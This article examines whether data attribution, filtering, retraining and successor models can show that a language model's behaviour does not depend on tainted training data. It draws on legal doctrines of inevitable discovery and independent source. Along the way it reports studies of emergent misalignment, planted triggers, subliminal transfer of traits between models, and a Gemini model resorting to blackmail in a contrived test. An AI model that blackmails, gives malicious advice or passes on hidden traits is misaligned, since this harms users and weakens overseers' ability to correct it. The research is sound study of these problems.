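Rankings of the most influential examples differed between the models that Paulo and colleagues tested. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the rankings from two runs of the same model scored 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly scored 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice. On career and educational advice, some pairs had negative scores, meaning their rankings tended to run in opposite directions.

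Retraining gave a less extreme result. Scores from Qwen or Llama models usually helped in choosing which examples to remove from Olmo's training data, though not as much as Olmo's own scores. Using a model from the same family didn't reliably help. A developer could use a cheaper model to find examples worth investigating, but it would be a mistake to rule out the 6,000 bad answers as an influence on one model because they scored low in another.

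### Choosing what to measure

Measuring loss on a whole answer diluted the signal in Li and colleagues' trigger experiment, and it can also point to the wrong subject. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked how to get revenge, it recommended buying a weapon on the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, though the link to food is harder to explain. Few of these groups had much to do with malice.

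Their alternative measures a trait inside the model. Earlier researchers had found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. If **a** is the activity at one layer and **v** is the direction for a trait, the behaviour in the influence formula becomes:

φ = **v** · **a**

This quantity is large when the model's activity points strongly along the "evil" direction, whatever words the model uses. The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the revenge answer, the new scores identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all from the malicious half of the training data.

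Kowal and colleagues then checked the rankings by retraining. They used four datasets of political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, each half good and half bad. In their main tests, removing the examples that scored highest for the "evil" direction reduced malicious answers more than removing those selected with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the most influential examples increased malicious answers. A model trained on all the code examples scored about 1 on a 100-point scale of malice, while one trained on only the top-ranked subset scored roughly ten times as high.

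A simpler method skips the gradients and measures only how far each training example points along the "evil" direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for influence functions. It worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples sound malicious, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics. A wrong answer to a sum doesn't look evil, even if training on thousands of them makes a model more evil. Catching such examples requires estimating the effect of training on them.

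The choice of behaviour matters less when it covers a broad range of questions. Rankings based on only half of Paulo and colleagues' 44 questions worked about as well as rankings based on all of them, and rankings based on personal advice still predicted misalignment on questions about safety. But somebody still has to choose the trait or the questions. Low scores for "evil" are weak evidence about sycophancy, and weaker evidence about a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

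### Deleting an example or rewriting it

In Paulo's experiments, removing high-scoring examples had a modest effect in the expected direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that even a modest effect in the expected direction can fail to appear with ordinary training data. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on 64,000 general examples. Then they picked the 1,600 examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it.

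When researchers deleted training examples chosen by their attribution scores, or doubled their weight, and then retrained, the results were no more reliable than with randomly chosen examples, and sometimes the models changed in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or numbers of examples didn't help. The choices looked sensible, though. One high-scoring example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer refused because she is fictional. A low-scoring example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the answer compared them anyway.

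The same examples had a large effect when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after they substituted refusals in 1,600 examples:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | High scorers rewritten | Low scorers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
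| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they measured refusal of harmful requests. On one safety test, OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% before any change. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught it to refuse reduced the score to 82.5%, while deleting random examples reduced it to 80.6%. Replacing the answers in the supposedly important examples with cheerful compliance cut the score to 41.6%, while doing the same to random examples cut it to 63.1%.

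The high-scoring questions were therefore ones where a new answer would teach the model a lot. That helps with repairing a model, but it doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour, because rewriting an answer both removes the old one and trains the model on a new one. If a developer replaces 6,000 bad answers with good ones and the harmful advice disappears, the good answers may have removed it whether or not the bad ones caused it.

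The conflict with Paulo's results is probably smaller than it looks. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a dataset in which every example contained bad advice. Luo and colleagues usually removed 2.5% of a general mixture, and the models could have learned to abstain through many other examples or during pretraining. Li and colleagues nearly eliminated a planted trigger by removing data, but that trigger also came from a concentrated set of examples. So far, deleting data based on attribution scores has worked best when the behaviour came from a fairly concentrated source.

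### Evidence of contribution and evidence of independence

Suppose the developer from the invented example scores all 120,000 fine-tuning examples for their influence on harmful advice. The 6,000 bad answers are 5% of the data, so about five of them would be in the top 100 by chance. If 90 are, that is good evidence that the bad answers contributed to the harmful advice. The evidence is stronger if retraining without the high scorers reduces the rate of harmful advice more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

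Even that wouldn't prove but-for dependence. The bad answers could fill the top of the list because they are about the right subject, even if the old forum posts in the pretraining data would have produced the same behaviour without them. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that, for "himself" and "which girls", the top ten contained only slightly more of the removed sentences on pairs where removal had made the difference than on other pairs.

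If only five bad answers land in the top 100, the harmful advice may still depend entirely on T. The test questions may not bring out the behaviour that the bad answers taught, or the method may have ranked short fragments and loosely related text above them. Every one of Paulo's examples was bad advice, including those that ranked in the bottom fifth. Their low scores meant that they had less effect than the others, and training on a small group of low scorers still made the model misaligned.

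An attribution method can miss relevant training data and still score well on the usual accuracy measures. Sindlinger's measure counts how many of the top ten sentences are relevant, so a method that found ten relevant sentences and missed ten thousand could score 100%. Ten are enough to show that the data contributed, but anyone who wants to show that the model is independent of the data has to account for the sentences the method missed.

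Attribution scores are also poor evidence for attenuation. An ordinary influence score for T could fall by 90% after later training without the link weakening. Luo and colleagues explain that each score uses the gradients and curvature of one checkpoint, and further training changes both, so scores from different checkpoints describe different local problems. Methods that follow the whole training run, such as MAGIC, are better suited to comparing T's influence before and after later training.

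Under *Nardone*, a defendant tries to trace evidence back to unlawful conduct, and the government can respond by proving that the evidence had an independent origin. High attribution scores, if confirmed by removing the data, could help with the defendant's task. A developer trying to clear a model is in the government's position, and low scores can't prove an independent origin.

### Would better approximations close the gap?

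Some of these failures may come from crude methods and fade as the methods improve. Averaged over the four grammar points, 54% of the sentences K-FAC found were relevant, compared with 40% for gradient similarity, so taking curvature into account clearly helped. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test MAGIC or SOURCE, because both need a lot of computation when there are many test questions. Either might have done much better at finding the responsible sentences.

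Further refining the methods that use less compute seems to add little. K-FAC and EK-FAC produce nearly identical rankings, and when Sindlinger and colleagues compared them on a smaller sample, their average hit rates were 55.9% and 56.1%. Paulo and colleagues also found that EK-FAC had only a small advantage over gradient similarity.

The larger difficulty in using attribution scores to show a model's independence from problematic data is that most methods estimate the effect of removing one example and retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues note that even an exact calculation of this effect can miss the effects of groups of examples.

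Paulo's results show how much even perfect scores of this kind could miss. The bad career advice raised misalignment from under 5% to about 45%, an increase of at least 40 percentage points. Yet removing 1,180 of the 5,900 examples at random barely changed the rate, so the average effect of removing just one must be close to zero. If a method scored every example by its exact individual effect, the scores would add up to far less than 40 points. Each score would still be correct, because removing almost any single example makes little difference while the others remain.

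A better method for this purpose would have to predict the effect of removing all of T at once, and researchers would have to test its predictions against models never trained on T.

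## Would the behaviour have appeared without the bad data?

Retraining without T is the direct test of inevitable discovery, but deleting examples also tends to shorten training, which can change behaviour by itself. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and tested checkpoints during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of its 40 training steps, and broad misalignment appeared only later. A developer who deletes the bad answers and trains for fewer steps might therefore get a better-behaved model partly because training ended sooner. The usual control is a third model, trained with the same number of examples removed at random.

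### Deleting the examples that look responsible

J Rosser and Dohun Lee used that control in an experiment published on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2026. They expected to remove some habits from a chat model by finding the training examples responsible, deleting them and retraining.

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model after pretraining and mid-training (a shorter stage on more selective text) but before fine-tuning. Repeating the full fine-tuning many times would have cost too much, so they instead trained a LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the fine-tuning set, about 25,000 examples. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

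The researchers chose seven habits that were stronger after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical theories, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. They wrote 100 test questions for each habit and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

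Then they scored every training example for each habit with four kinds of method. In the simplest, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) read each example and rated how much it might encourage the habit, even indirectly. The second used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the habit in a model's internal activity. The third compared the change fine-tuning made to the model's activity on each example with the change it made on questions that bring out the habit. The fourth was EK-FAC, the influence method from the previous sections.

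For each method, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal, then repeated this with 25%. Refusal fell, but the other habits mostly stayed, and at 10% the targeted removals did no better than random ones. The retrained model behind the probe's apparent success with ethical theories had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the starting model on every other habit too.

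The result for feelings is the most surprising, because only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Each method removed 2,500 examples, yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data in the order the judge recommended. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed examples at random.

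These failures may mean that the habits don't depend on any small part of the data, or that the methods picked the wrong part. Rosser and Lee had no list of bad examples to start from, so their T was a guess.

### Training on code alone

In their next experiment, which didn't rely on scores, they fine-tuned the starting model on coding problems only, and separately on reasoning and science problems only. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing. The habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning, and refusals didn't increase.

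This is better evidence for inevitable discovery than the removals are. The coding-only model never trained on any of the other fine-tuning examples, so none of them can have been necessary for the habits it acquired. If a developer's T consisted of slanted political answers, for example, the developer could not attribute all of the model's liberal lean to those answers.

Refusal was different in every test. Removing examples found by either the judge or the probe reduced it. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples ranked by these methods to the coding-only data, refusal came back, and it was stronger than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together, these results are good evidence that refusal depended on an identifiable part of the fine-tuning data.

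Rosser and Lee also tried editing the data. Bold text is easy to find because it has a pair of asterisks at each end, so they stripped out the asterisks and retrained. The share of answers with bold text didn't fall. A commenter on the post disputes this result. The commenter understood that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data, and reported that removing bold text from other data did help in a quick replication done with Claude's help. The starting model in that replication already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original. The commenter warned that the replication could be off in subtle ways, and the same may be true of the original, so the bold-text result is the weakest part of the case against filtering.

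### A source that is narrow and labelled

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee set up a case in which they knew the source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not. Each method then had to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove:

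| How Rosser and Lee chose the 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Change in internal activity | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| The true labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

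The judge found 97% of the bad advice, and the misalignment disappeared. EK-FAC left a misalignment rate only 1.8 points lower than random removal did. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so that gap is about the size of its sampling error, even before counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activity method but left twice as much misalignment. That may be chance, or EK-FAC may have missed the more harmful examples.

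Removing the bad financial advice worked here because the ordinary conversations couldn't cause the behaviour without it. Such advice is also easy for a reader to recognise. By contrast, no group of examples stands out as the cause of a liberal lean, and whatever a developer leaves in the training set seems able to produce it.

The developer in the invented example is somewhere in between. The 6,000 bad answers are known, so the developer can delete them quickly without using a judge or a probe. But nobody has checked that the other 114,000 examples and the pretraining text are harmless, the way Rosser and Lee checked their ordinary conversations.

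### Spread through the data, or there before fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the habits that survived. Fine-tuning might teach them through small traces in nearly every example, so that no subset matters much. Or the model might have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of one or more assistant characters that almost any chat-like training would bring out.

The first explanation resembles subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from outputs that show no sign of it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that filtering individual tokens worked much better against this than filtering whole examples. Deleting whole examples may be too crude when each carries only a small trace of the trait.

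There is more evidence for the second explanation, at least for Olmo 3. Its mid-training used 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, and included an instruction dataset that the Olmo team later reused for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee tested the model without fine-tuning. When they started its reply with "Okay,", the usual opening of Olmo 3's reasoning, most of the habits moved towards their fine-tuned level, and some reached it. They also took answers from the published fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had both models continue. For most habits, the model without fine-tuning continued much as the fine-tuned one did. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which the model seems to have learned during fine-tuning.

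If mid-training were the whole explanation, filtering should work well on a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee tried this with a version of Olmo 3 that had only been pretrained. They had to fine-tune it for four times as long before it behaved like an assistant, and it then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering helped somewhat more than before, mainly with validating feelings, but still less than they expected. So either ordinary web text already supplies much of the basis for these habits, or the traces are spread through the fine-tuning data. The right explanation probably differs between habits. It looks like fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings and filtering still couldn't remove the habit, which fits the first explanation better.

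These results come from a rough copy of the real process. Only 49% of the quick model's answers counted as usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published model. Models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants overall, so some of the measured changes may reflect competence rather than the habit. The problem doesn't seem limited to this set-up, though, since Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

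Which explanation is right matters to a developer who relies on inevitable discovery. Suppose T is a tenth of the fine-tuning data, the rest is clean, and the habit survives retraining without T. The claim then succeeds under either explanation. But suppose all the fine-tuning data came from a forbidden source. If the model had the habit before fine-tuning, clean fine-tuning data would probably bring it out too, and the claim can still succeed. If every example taught a little of the habit, it depends on the forbidden data as a whole, even though it would survive the removal of any one tenth, as in the asbestos case but with thousands of contributors. Retraining without a tenth of the data gives the same result under both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

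### Knowledge that did disappear

Filtering has worked much better on factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. They wanted to publish their methods safely, so they tested the models on harmless facts that someone working on such weapons would need to know.

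Their filter began with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. The strictest version deleted every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. Other versions sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount. They also kept the model design and training settings the same. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, writes in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that keeping these the same justifies causal claims about the filtering.

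| Test | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, choosing from four listed answers | 42.97% | 33.99–36.75% | 25% |
| Biology questions, rating each answer without seeing the others | 36.34% | 24.44–26.77% | about 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53–57.88% | not applicable |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second test, and their general abilities barely changed. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers, they scored below the unfiltered model, which suggests that they had never learned the material, rather than learned it without showing it.

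The first test is less reassuring, because the filtered models kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of this may come from skill at spotting plausible options, although O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A developer who reported only one test could therefore say either that the knowledge was gone or that much of it remained, depending on which test they chose.

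The result has other limits. The filtered models could answer many of the questions when the prompt included a relevant passage, so a model with a search tool might still be dangerous. The researchers studied only one size of model and did not fine-tune it to be an assistant. The list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. With the strictest filter, the drop in scores therefore comes from removing a good deal of harmless biology along with T.

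O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as how a particular virus mutates, because it comes from a small subset of documents. Propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from many kinds of text. This is speculation, but it fits Rosser and Lee's results well, except that filtering did reduce refusal, which is also a propensity.

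In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that text about AI contributed to a model's misaligned choices, but more than half of those choices remained without it. They pretrained models of the same size with and without such text to test whether a model learns how an AI is supposed to act from stories about treacherous machines. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned course of action. Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. Adding invented accounts of well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, reduced the rates much more, to 9% and 6%. But this improvement, like the one from rewriting answers in fine-tuning, doesn't show what originally caused the misaligned choices.

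### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to train several models of each kind, so the drop from 45% to 31% comes from a single pair of models. They repeated each test with eight versions of the prompt, which measures how much the wording matters but not how much a second model trained on the same data would have differed.

Changing only the random seed can make a large difference. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned both times, and three did so with only one of the seeds. Anyone who had trained one of those three just once could have concluded that the insecure code caused misalignment or that it didn't, depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured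 how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests. They attributed only about half of the variation to the models' pretraining data, and the rest to differences between training runs.

Finding no statistically significant difference between a few models trained with T and a few trained without it is not enough to clear T. That result is compatible with T having no effect, but it may be equally compatible with T having a large one. If T does have an effect, the test is more likely to miss it when the developer trains fewer models. Accepting a non-significant result as proof would therefore make the weakest experiment the easiest way to clear T.

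An equivalence test starts from the assumption that T has a sizeable effect, and the developer needs enough evidence to rule that out. The developer first sets a margin, the largest effect that would count as negligible, and then calculates a range of plausible values for the true effect. The test succeeds only if the whole range lies within the margin.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. The developer trains n models with T and n without, and the average rates of harmful advice differ by 1 point. Within each group, the rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is the run-to-run spread. The calculation is:

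standard error = 4 × √(2/n)

90% interval = 1 ± t × standard error

The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is about 1.7 for both of these group sizes. The interval is 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because the procedure uses two tests, one for each end of the margin, and each allows a 5% risk of error.

| Models in each group | Standard error | 90% interval for the effect of T | Entirely between −3 and 3? |
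|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 points | −1.8 to 3.8 points | No |
| 48 | 0.82 points | −0.4 to 2.4 points | Yes |

With 12 models in each group, the interval includes zero, so the developer hasn't shown that T has an effect. It also extends to 3.8, so the developer hasn't shown that the effect is negligible. With 48 in each group, the observed difference is still 1 point, but the interval fits within the margin, so the developer can claim equivalence. Asking each model more questions would not have narrowed the interval as much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models.

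The answer also depends on the margin. With a margin of 2 points and the same observed difference, even 48 models in each group would be too few, and about 88 would be needed.

Courts might accept less certainty, since *Nix* requires only that lawful discovery was more likely than not. If nobody had any prior reason to expect a particular effect, the results from 12 models in each group would make it about 87% likely that the true effect lies within the 3-point margin, which would comfortably satisfy *Nix*. That may be enough to let a developer keep a useful ability, but a 13% chance of being wrong is harder to accept when the behaviour is advice that could injure someone.

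### What the proof costs

Showing equivalence in this example takes 96 trained models. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, whose later training stages took about nine days, training them one after another would take more than two years if T was in the fine-tuning data and more than 12 years if T was in the pretraining data.

Pretraining that many models is also expensive when the models are smaller. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so 96 runs would take 1.92 million hours. That is about 625 days on a cluster of 128 H100s, which is what O'Brien and colleagues used. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained only a handful of models, under a computing contract worth $476,000. Even Rosser and Lee, with their adapter and 1% sample, spent more time and money on retraining than on all their scoring methods.

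The nine-day figure assumes that every run restarts from the same checkpoint. This saves time but limits the claim to what would have happened to that base model. For bad fine-tuning data, that is usually what the developer wants to know, because the base model already existed when the bad answers were added.

The expense also limits who can check the claim. In *Nix*, the court asked for historical facts that the other side could verify or challenge. EleutherAI notes that few organisations study pretraining in public, and that companies with enough computing power have reasons to keep quiet about their data, including the risk of copyright lawsuits. If a developer reports that it cleared its model with 96 runs, hardly anyone else could repeat them.

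Running the experiment on smaller stand-in models saves compute, but it can make T look less harmful than it is. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights. A developer who tested the insecure code on an 8-billion-weight stand-in would probably have found nothing. The effect of model size depends on the data, since training on bad career advice made a 7-billion-weight Olmo model badly misaligned.

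Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern with knowledge. They removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The smaller models did badly on medical exam questions even without filtering, so their scores could not show whether filtering had an effect.

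In both cases, a test on a small model would have underestimated the data's effect on a large one. An effect in a stand-in is therefore good reason to suspect that T contributed to the full-size model's behaviour, but finding no effect is only weak evidence that it didn't. The developer could train stand-ins of several sizes and check whether the effect of T grows. Extending that trend to the full-size model would add another hypothetical step, though, and courts have been wary of inevitable discovery claims that depend on too many such steps.

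## Can a successor model count as an independent source?

A developer who can't afford 96 training runs may still be able to afford one new model, which is all the independent source test requires, as long as that model's lineage is free of T. A candidate often exists already, because developers regularly replace their models. But a clean lineage is hard to verify, because an old model can influence a new one in ways that a search of the new model's training data won't reveal.

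### What a separate lineage requires

A successor has a separate lineage if it meets four conditions:

- Its training data contains nothing from T.
- Its weights don't come from the tainted model, or from any other model trained on T.
- The tainted model didn't write, choose or grade any of its training data.
- Nothing that the tainted model revealed prompted the developer's decisions about it.

If the weights of both models are public, outsiders can check the second condition. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) devised statistical tests of whether two models were trained from the same random starting weights. They ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. The tests worked even when developers had copied a model's weights and trained them on another 750 billion tokens. But the tests cover only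 weights, so by definition a student model trained entirely on another model's outputs counts as independent if its starting weights were its own.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes broader tests of whether a model or text is independent of a given model. These tests require knowing at least part of the order in which the given model was trained on its data, and companies are often reluctant to disclose that for fear of copyright claims.

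The condition about decisions comes from *Murray*, which required that the agents' look inside the warehouse not have prompted them to apply for a warrant. Suppose a developer learns from the tainted model that pirated medical textbooks greatly improve its explanations, and then buys a licence for the same books. The successor's data is lawful, but the piracy may have prompted the purchase. A plan to buy the books that predates the discovery would help the developer's case, much as a warrant application half-written before an illegal search helps the police.

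Read strictly, this condition would disqualify nearly every successor, since the same engineers usually build both models and can't forget what they learned. Even the decision to leave T out responds to the tainted model's faults. It makes more sense to count only decisions that pass on an advantage gained from T, and to apply the condition when the complaint is about how the developer obtained the data. If the complaint is about harmful behaviour, the tainted model's outputs are a much greater worry.

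### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from a teacher model to a student model through data that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say cats.

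Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, note that Cloud's student models also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from misaligned teacher models.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding that the signal is mostly in a few digits, at the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different ones. When researchers stopped the student from learning at those positions, most of the transfer disappeared. Reading the numbers alone would not reveal these positions, because identifying them requires comparing teachers.

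### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data can't move it away from the teacher if the training step is small enough, as measured by the loss that the teacher's training reduced.

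A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to see why. Suppose one small step of training on cat text moves the teacher's weights by (0.2, 0.1), and suppose the model's output on number prompts is 3a − b. The teacher's output on numbers has then risen by 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. The student is still at the starting weights and learns to imitate the new output. Gradient descent moves it along (3, −1), in proportion to the gap of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, its step is (0.15, −0.05). Multiplying the two movements weight by weight and adding up gives:

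0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.025

The sum equals the learning rate times the square of the gap, 0.1 × 0.5², so it can't be negative. Here it is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. That direction reduced the loss on cat text, so the student's loss on cat text also falls slightly, although the student trained only on numbers.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the effect. If cat training happened to leave the teacher's numbers unchanged, the gap would be zero and nothing would pass to the student. The argument also depends on a and b having the same functions in both models. In a student with different starting weights, they have other functions, so a step towards the teacher's numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

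### Different starting weights weaken the effect

If transfer required shared weights, a developer could prevent it by starting from new ones. Some experiments support this premise. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in the full number experiment between an OLMo and a Qwen model, in either direction, for any of three animals. The Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

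Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked harder and did find some. They trained thousands of small students on teachers' numbers, along with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. Then they counted how many students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did. The first four rows below are for versions of Pythia, a model with 160 million weights:

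| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

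Far more students beat every control than chance would explain, even in the last two rows. The gains there are mostly tiny, though one student that shared neither property gained 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability. New starting weights therefore make hidden inheritance much weaker and less likely, but don't rule it out.

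Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained one student with Qwen's default system prompt, and it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With an empty prompt, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. This sensitivity makes the effect less likely to cause problems by accident, but it also means that a developer who tests with the wrong prompt will miss it.

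It can last through many generations. Vo and colleagues taught a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its numbers, trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on up to the tenth generation. In three such chains, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never did so in 300 answers. (The researchers picked two of the three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so other chains might fade faster.)

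The tenth-generation students didn't mention owls once in 180 answers when tested with an empty system prompt. But on all 20 test questions, their internal activity still leaned in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. When the difference in activity between these students and the original model was added to the original, it mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers with the same empty prompt. A score of zero on a behavioural test is therefore poor evidence that the successor inherited nothing.

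### A teacher that only grades

A developer might avoid the tainted model's text and use the model only to guide the successor's training. Askin and colleagues tested this with a Llama model. They made several teachers misaligned on narrow topics, until the teachers gave misaligned answers about 83% of the time. The students started from the original model, which gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. One group of students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, after a filter had removed any misaligned ones, and their rate rose to 57.6%.

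Another group of students wrote their own answers, and the teachers supplied only the probability they would have given each token in those answers. This group reached 67.2%, although none of its training text came from a teacher. In a similar experiment on a Qwen model, the researchers also deleted the student's misaligned answers before every update, and the student still became just as misaligned.

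The choice of training text affected how much misalignment passed from teacher to student. When the students solved mathematics problems instead, the second group's rate of misaligned answers dropped to 24.5%. When the text was the official solutions to those problems and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token, students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, still above the original level.

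A search of those official solutions would find none of the tainted model's writing, because its influence came through the probabilities. The third condition therefore has to cover grades, rankings and probabilities as well as text. Companies commonly use an existing model to produce all of these when they train a new one.

### Blackmail and date confusion

Google DeepMind studied a more realistic case of inheritance, between two of its own models with different starting weights. Gemini 3 Flash had some odd traits after fine-tuning, and the researchers wanted to know where they came from. When summarising documents from 2026, it often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test that gave it the opportunity.

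They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, which has no particular connection with either trait. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, changing only the answers. Both traits persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model in the same family, but not with answers from Olmo's own set or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. So whether these traits persisted depended on the source of the answers. A third trait, showing distress when users repeatedly call an answer wrong, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on the source of the answers.

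The researchers then looked for the answers that produced these traits. For 540 prompts, about 5% of the total, Olmo's or Gemini's answer contained role-play. When they used Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, the blackmail went away. When they did the reverse, it came back. Swapping the answers to the 734 prompts (about 7%) where either answer mentioned a date had the same effect on date confusion. But when they dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, both traits stayed almost as strong as before.

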